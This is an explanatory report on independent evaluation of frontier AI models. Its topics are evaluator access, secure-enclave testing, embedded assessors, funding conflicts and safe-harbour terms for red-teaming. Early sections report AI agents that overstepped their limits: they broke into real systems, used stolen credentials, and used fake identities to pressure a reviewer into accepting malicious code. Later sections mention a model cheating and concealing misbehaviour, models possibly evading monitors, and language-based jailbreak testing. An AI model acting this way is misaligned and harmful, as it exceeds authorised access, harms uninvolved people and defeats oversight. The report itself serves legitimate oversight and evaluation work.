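In the summer of 2026, several tests affected people who had nothing to do with them, which is another reason for caution. Evaluators commonly turn off a model's filters and have it attack practice systems to find out how much it could help a hacker. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's internal testing, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. In the other incidents, the models were running in outside evaluators' test environments.

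On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured third-party environment had left that access open.

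OpenAI (2026) described a similar mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, where it found and used credentials. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data.

AISI's case was different because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The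 reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several mistakes made this more likely. AISI hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

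These figures also show how a small number of runs can miss rare failures. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. If one in 35 is its true rate, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of seeing any such behaviour. Even that estimate is rough, because the runs were not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and agents also found and used accounts from earlier runs.

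Greater access for outsiders might not have predicted any of this. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, yet it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A developer could run a solvable exercise 30,000 times and still not know what its model would do with an impossible one. Anthropic has since added to its tests a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

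### Which restrictions are still in force?

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its records. It soon restarted internal tests but kept outside evaluators from running cyber tests on pre-release models for what Reuters called "several weeks". Anthropic had lifted that pause by 31 August. Some high-risk training environments were still on hold then, but this didn't restrict outside testing.

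Anthropic replaced the pause with conditions for everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Evaluators run the tests in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Before the real test, they have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision.
- They confirm that each challenge has a solution.
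- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of factual claims that might turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of scope.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. These precautions are sensible, and AISI has adopted similar ones, including live monitoring and a rule that staff must justify internet access. But real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do for them, and evaluators now need Anthropic's cooperation to run the more realistic version.

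OpenAI's response is less clear. On 4 August it announced a review of outside testing, covering internet access, reduced safeguards, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. It did not announce a ban, and Irregular paused its own evaluations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also restricted testing of advanced models that could run code or use external tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, which cites The Verge. It is unclear whether the restriction applied to outside evaluators or how long it lasted. Fortune reported on 18 August that smaller-scale evaluations were continuing. The two-week pause OpenAI announced that day applied to training.

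### How AVERI tested Gemini without showing Google the questions

Safer test environments don't resolve the conflict between keeping an evaluator's questions secret and keeping a developer's weights secret. Evaluators who use a developer's API have to trust the developer not to keep their questions, while a developer that hands over its weights has to trust the evaluators. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators with direct access to weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, for instance as employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

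In August 2026, Google and AVERI reported a test that avoided both options. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't read.

The enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. It also produces a signed hash, or digital fingerprint, of the running software. An outsider can compare this fingerprint with the one they expect, and so check that nobody has swapped in a program that copies their data. The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would normally have to work together to defeat the protection.

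Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
3. If necessary, each supplies a mock version of its model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
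4. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model into the enclave over an encrypted connection. The evaluator sends the questions and any analysis code in the same way.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out sections that contain trade secrets, as long as software in the enclave confirms that those sections use only functions from an approved list. None of the approved functions can send data out.
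6. When both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the model on the questions and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the exchange. The AILuminate questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the answers and graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and that AVERI did not see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the same method with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, used only public material: the old GPT-2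 model and five rows of a biology dataset.

The new test shows that two organizations can use an enclave with a real commercial model and a real private benchmark. The public can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is. MINT Research reports that AVERI, which took no payment for the work, gave its results to Google confidentially and that nobody published a score.

The protection was also weaker than the full design. Google's engineers would have needed too much time to rebuild the model's code from open-source parts, so some of the code remained proprietary. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact version of the operating system. Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on these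 points, although an enclave is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

Evaluators also can't be sure that the tested model is the one customers use. The fingerprint identifies the software in the enclave, but the evaluator can't see the weights, so a developer could in principle supply a better-behaved version. Evaluators could partly check this by asking the enclave model and the public product the same non-secret questions and comparing the answers.

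Larger models will be harder to test in this way. Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor, whereas the largest models need many processors with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues describe testing on that kind of setup as the next milestone. Citing Nvidia's figures, they put an enclave's computing overhead below 5%, and they say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Until that work becomes routine, an evaluator with a week before a launch could easily spend most of the week on it.

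AVERI had essentially black-box access to the model itself, since it sent questions and received answers. An enclave could in principle let evaluators run code on a model's activations and take away only a summary. Charnock and colleagues see such tools as one way to make AL3 practical, but the parties would have to agree on how much a summary could reveal about the model's design.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. Trask and colleagues speculate that it could also make tests of very capable models safer, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the fingerprint, which would stop the run. The fingerprint check would not have helped AISI, whose agents left the test environment intact and used the internet access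 they had. A sealed enclave would have stopped them, as would any other environment without an internet connection, but no such environment can show how a model behaves with internet access.

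## How independent is an evaluator working inside an AI company?

An enclave can keep an evaluator's questions secret, but the evaluator still sees only the answers of a finished model. METR wanted more access than that after it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice something worse. A better-behaved successor could worry METR more, because it might have become more honest or might have learned to avoid the company's monitors. METR thinks an evaluator could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

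Embedded evaluators get some of that access. They are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months and use some of the same systems as its staff. They can learn much more than SecureBio could in eight days with GPT-5.5. But they also depend more on the company, which gives them access to the records and can choose not to invite them back.

### Five powers over an evaluator

Asking whether an evaluator is "independent" is usually less productive than asking who chose it, who decides what it investigates, who pays it, who controls what it sees, and who approves what it publishes. The same organization can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. METR, for example, takes no money from developers, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

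Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. METR, whose staff contributed to it, says it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Of the five powers, choosing the evaluator, setting its questions and paying it most directly affect independence. Control over records and staff affects access, and approval of the final report affects transparency.

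It makes sense to cover all three subjects in one standard, because a company could be generous with one and strict with another. For example, it could give an evaluator access to every record but forbid publication, or let the evaluator publish freely but show them almost nothing.

AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it, so an evaluator that insists on good terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate complaints and, if necessary, expel members. With that kind of enforcement, an evaluator's adoption of a standard would be better evidence of how it is likely to behave under pressure.

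### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the resulting post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check for confidential information and leave the safety conclusions alone. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions or tone after the review.

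METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Outsiders can't reach those conclusions themselves, so OpenAI could block the findings for which METR's access was most valuable. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

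OpenAI doesn't seem to have abused this power, but a right to block can affect a report even if nobody uses it, because an evaluator who expects a difficult conversation with a company's lawyers may choose milder words in the first draft. Readers have only METR's word that this didn't happen, though METR did publish the terms, which counts in its favour.

METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it has strict rules for handling these secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 show that leaks are a real risk. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure.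 METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The June terms were still an improvement on METR's informal pilots of 2023.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced much better terms on 15 October 2026, after hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

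Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These conversations could matter as much as the system access, because an engineer can mention problems that nobody has written down or that someone reading only documents wouldn't know to look for.

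METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters reports that METR also promised to describe the scope and limits of its access.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, since customers have a right to privacy and companies need to consult their lawyers in confidence. Excluding architecture is harder to defend, because architecture can determine whether a monitor works. METR's assessment of four companies relied on private architectural details for its finding about written reasoning. If a future design allowed long hidden reasoning, an evaluator unaware of the architecture might put too much trust in a transcript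 that showed no problems. Anthropic could tell METR about such a change, but METR would be relying on it to do so.

METR has the best of three kinds of access that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly dispute.
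- **Third tier.** Evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed the gap in the contractors' filters. It is the evaluator with the most relevant expertise, but it has the narrowest access and the weakest right to publish, which looks odd beside METR's position. SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable findings doesn't help much if the developer can refuse to release the review. Some biological information should never be published, but that is a reason to allow redactions, not a veto. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

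The arrangement with METR has not prevented unwelcome publicity and may have produced some. On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that these findings added to fears that companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

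### Four assessors with four jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November and gave each a different task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the detail:

- **Apollo Research** has six people on a four-month project. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
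- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitors.
- **Goodfire** is analysing models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.
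- **Transluce** is examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, to find out what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI announced its arrangements with METR, Apollo and Goodfire together, but they are quite different. METR can choose its questions within one training run. Apollo has four claims to test, including that training gave models no incentive for subversion and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but OpenAI isn't an ordinary client if it has considered buying the company.

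Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically hard to provide, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, and can suggest others.

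Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo was worried about a training run but not why, though Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusion.

The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true, or look for independent proof, for instance in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest and the logs are outside the agreed access, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't tell the public about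 the monitor.

This rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should try to confirm a serious allegation before publishing it. But a good auditor would do that without the rule, and could then decide that consistent accounts from three engineers were enough. Apollo's terms instead give OpenAI a say in whether testimony counts as evidence about the company.

The table compares the June post with the two embedded arrangements for which the terms are clearest.

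| | METR at OpenAI, June | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it investigates | Mainly the model's capabilities, using METR's own tests | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| What it sees | The model, its chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems |
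| Contact with staff | Mostly through information OpenAI supplied | Staff encouraged to share information | Authorized employees |
| Control over publication | OpenAI approves the post | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Redactions, including of evidence; attestation or independent proof for what staff say |

Apollo is more independent than METR was in June, because OpenAI has given up the right to suppress a finding for being unfavourable, but less independent than METR is at Anthropic on almost every point. In every case the company chooses its evaluators (top row) and can choose different ones next time.

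### Is this "employee-like access"?

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

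If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may be the most damaging restriction, because the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from are often the ones nobody thought to list, and some may not want their managers to know they made contact. In a proposal published the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

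OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help develop best practices. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access included some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

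The reply is partly right. No formal standard covers this kind of work, and a pilot with four organizations is a reasonable way to learn. But AEF-1 already dealt with independence, access and transparency, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a large developer could offer more. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain the missing Slack access, since Altman's own phrase was a fairly clear guide, and an employee would have trouble doing the job without Slack.

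OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz argues that the company seems to be retreating from the September pledge, but he is glad the work is happening at all, with credible partners and no one forcing OpenAI to do it. His view seems fair for a first phase. If the same limits remain after Apollo's four months, it will be harder to describe them as a pilot.

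A lawsuit may also make OpenAI more cautious. California sued the company shortly before the announcement and, ITPro reports, cited 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. Lawyers defending the case would have reason to restrict what employees tell outsiders who intend to publish.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees already had reason to be careful. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

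Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

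Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. Wang said the firings were a warning to everyone still at the company not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

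OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed in their letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

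The two sides may agree on more than it appears. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. So contact with an outside group was probably part of the case, and the two sides dispute whether the researchers went beyond what their jobs allowed. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide.

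Even if OpenAI was right about these three people, its employees have seen a colleague lose his job after serving as an evaluator's contact. A sensible engineer would now say less to METR or Apollo. Approved contact lists could help, because they tell employees which conversations the company permits. They would help more if OpenAI also published rules on what those employees may say and guaranteed not to punish honest mistakes.

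Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It hasn't so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which it ran with a researcher from Redwood. Much of that work may have predated the dismissals, so the November agreement is better evidence that the relationship survived.

### Free tokens and other conflicts

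METR refuses payment from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by people who work for frontier developers. It does use free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in amounts it describes as significant. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Free tokens create a milder conflict of interest than cash, because METR can't pay salaries with them and a developer that wants METR to test its model has to supply access somehow. But long agent tests use a great many tokens, and if a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy them or do less work. The access itself matters even more, because METR's reputation rests partly on seeing things that others can't, and a company can hurt it by not inviting it back. Refusing money doesn't prevent this, though METR has at least shown that it can criticize a company that gives it access,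 as it did with Anthropic's February risk report.

Other evaluators do accept money. OpenAI offers outside assessors direct payment, subsidized use of its models or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. It also describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator who is free to reach any conclusion about one model can still wonder whether the company will hire it to test the next one.

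METR can afford to refuse because its donors have become much more generous. In late 2025, it was seeking roughly $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million. In August 2026, it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since commitments may cover several years, but METR clearly doesn't need a developer's fee to survive.

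Few groups could follow its example. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient for a large evaluation industry. Smaller groups may have to either charge developers or not do the work.

### What financial auditors do when the client pays

Companies have long hired and paid the accountants who check their books, so researchers have had time to study whether this biases audits. In the best-known case, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. In 2002 the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board and created a public body to inspect audit firms, but companies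 still pay their own auditors.

Some research on financial auditors suggests that evaluators can stay independent of the companies that pay them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can survive another year is supposed to warn investors, and clients hate these warnings. If higher fees made auditors more lenient, those who earned more from a client should have issued fewer warnings. The researchers found no significant link between fees and warnings, and suggested that auditors have too much to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

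People seem to read unclear evidence in favour of whoever they think they are working for. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half imagined that they had been hired by a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts. The imagined client paid them nothing, so fear of losing a fee can't explain the difference.

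AI risk assessment looks more like the experiment than the bankruptcy warnings. A company's failure is a clear event, and an auditor who missed the signs may end up in court. No comparable event proves that a model's risk was "low" rather than "very low", and few evaluators have to worry about an inspector or a lawsuit from people who relied on their report. The reassuring result about distressed companies therefore doesn't transfer very well to AI evaluation.

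The experiment is also a warning to evaluators who refuse money. METR's six employees at Anthropic work near the people whose judgements they assess, with the same tools and many of the same worries. They may come to see problems the same way without noticing. METR could reduce this risk by rotating staff and by having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic challenge the conclusions, though strict confidentiality rules make such challenges harder.

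The Andersen problem could also return in a more familiar form. Anthropic is working on a partnership with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. A consulting company may want many kinds of business from an AI developer, and readers of its evaluations would need to know what they are.

### Who else could pay?

The strongest evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other people rechecked some of their measurements, and the auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors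 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer, and a second team can't recheck a judgement as easily as a smoke reading. Still, the old system failed badly in Gujarat, and the new one addressed three of the weaknesses that AI evaluation has now: the company chooses the evaluator, may pay it, and seldom faces a second check.

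With a pooled fund, no single company would be paying its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund in which frontier developers combine their money, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders and providing the first instalment. But the developers control the Forum, and an evaluator that annoyed all of them could still lose its funding. A compulsory levy would be safer if an outside body collected and distributed it. The US body that inspects audit firms gets most of its money from fees on listed companies, which don't decide how it spends the money.

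Governments already pay for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has helped fund METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Public money doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, and a government can pay for tests that don't interest any company or donor. But public funding can disappear after an election, and a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed isn't a neutral client.

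Philanthropy suits METR because it leaves the group free to choose its questions and to say no to a company. But donors have interests too, and some may own shares in AI companies, so evaluators should disclose who funds them even when no developer does. Gifts also tend to go to well-known groups. A new evaluator with an unfashionable method might find it easier to get funding from a levy or a public grant.

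Random assignment would remove the company's choice of evaluator, which none of these funding sources does by itself. But it would be awkward with so few evaluators. It could assign METR to review virology or SecureBio to review agent monitoring, and some fields may have only one or two qualified groups. An outside body could instead keep a list of approved evaluators for each subject and choose among them, at random when there are enough.

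Rechecking an evaluator's work would be an easier first step. A second evaluator could review a random sample of the same material, such as a few dozen transcripts from METR's search of OpenAI's training run, and publish how often the two disagreed. The second evaluator would need the same access as METR, which only OpenAI can grant for now.

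## What can researchers test without a company's permission?

Few outsiders get the kind of access METR has. Most use a paid account under the same terms of service as any other customer. They can ask a commercial model ordinary questions and study the answers, but the leading developers' terms forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A researcher who wants to test those safeguards must get permission, break the rules or study an open-weight model instead.

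### Where a test can stop

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English will answer them in Zulu. She writes 200 requests, translates them and plans to send each one ten times.

The contract is the first obstacle. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT accounts, forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to extract the model's output automatically, so the researcher can't use a script to send her 2,000 prompts. The API suits scripts better, but a 2025 copy of its separate contract, OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, also bans bypassing safeguards. In early October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization. It exempts security research, but only on systems that the researcher owns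 or has permission to test, so she would need permission to test Claude under that exemption.

A plain question in Zulu doesn't obviously count as bypassing safeguards, since a Zulu speaker might ask it innocently. A researcher who chose Zulu hoping the safeguards would fail has a weaker case. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, with particular complications for security research. A researcher who wants to run the same experiment on all five companies' models may therefore have to check each company's terms.

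A researcher who opens a second account to protect her main one may break the company's rules. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration, and Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection or to return after a ban.

Once she starts, automatic filters will block some of her requests. Anthropic's policy states that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules, but it still complicates her results. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider has trouble telling whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut off the answer. A hidden restriction would be worse. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes Anthropic's plan to covertly limit the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing competing models.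 Anthropic made the limits visible after researchers objected.

If Anthropic suspects a researcher of a violation, it can warn her or slow, suspend or close her account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with research, but a company would struggle to examine each case closely at that rate. OpenAI lets users appeal through its support team, though its terms contain no exemption for research. A ban would also end any other work the researcher does with the account.

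Even if nobody objects to her work, she has to pay for all those answers, and OpenAI doesn't normally refund payments. The developer may also update or retire the model halfway through, in which case her first and last thousand answers would come from different systems.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to independent researchers who test their models. Many of the group had done such testing themselves, and they knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney blocked email addresses and credit cards, which made it hard to open a new account.

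The first promise is a legal safe harbour. The company agrees not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the research, and treats the work as authorized under computer-crime and copyright law. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The promise binds only the company, not prosecutors.

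A researcher with only that promise could still lose her account, so the second promise is a technical safe harbour. Under it, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it doesn't restrict a project because the results might hurt its interests. It offers an access programme with independent and timely review, explains its suspensions, hears appeals and restores wrongly suspended accounts.

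In return, the researcher must test only the systems the company has included, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She mustn't disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users. If the model reveals somebody's private information, she must stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

All of this depends on who decides what "good faith" means. Longpre and colleagues adapt a definition from the US Department of Justice: the person tests solely to find or fix a flaw, takes care to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve safety. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge this. Such a safe harbour gives researchers little protection, because a company could withdraw it from anyone whose findings it disliked. Under the proposal, a researcher could defend her conduct in court if the company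 sued.

Account suspensions need a faster procedure, and the proposal sketches one:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers her name, institution, API key, timetable and the sensitive topics she will test.
2. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff look up the registration. They check that she belongs to a recognized institution, that the flagged requests match her plan and that she hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
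3. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it then contacts her institution and explains why.
4. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed period such as 30 days.

This would help the university researcher a good deal. It would do less for the artist, who had no institution to vouch for him.

### What companies offered then, and what they offer now

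The proposal included a survey of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of them had a full legal safe harbour for research on model behaviour. OpenAI came closest. It extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but the scope was still ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

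More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. OpenAI's January 2026 terms don't mention the protection the company added in 2024, so anyone planning to rely on it should ask for written confirmation.

Companies have made more progress on receiving reports than on permitting the research behind them, though the progress is uneven. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, described the position in August:

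| Company | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
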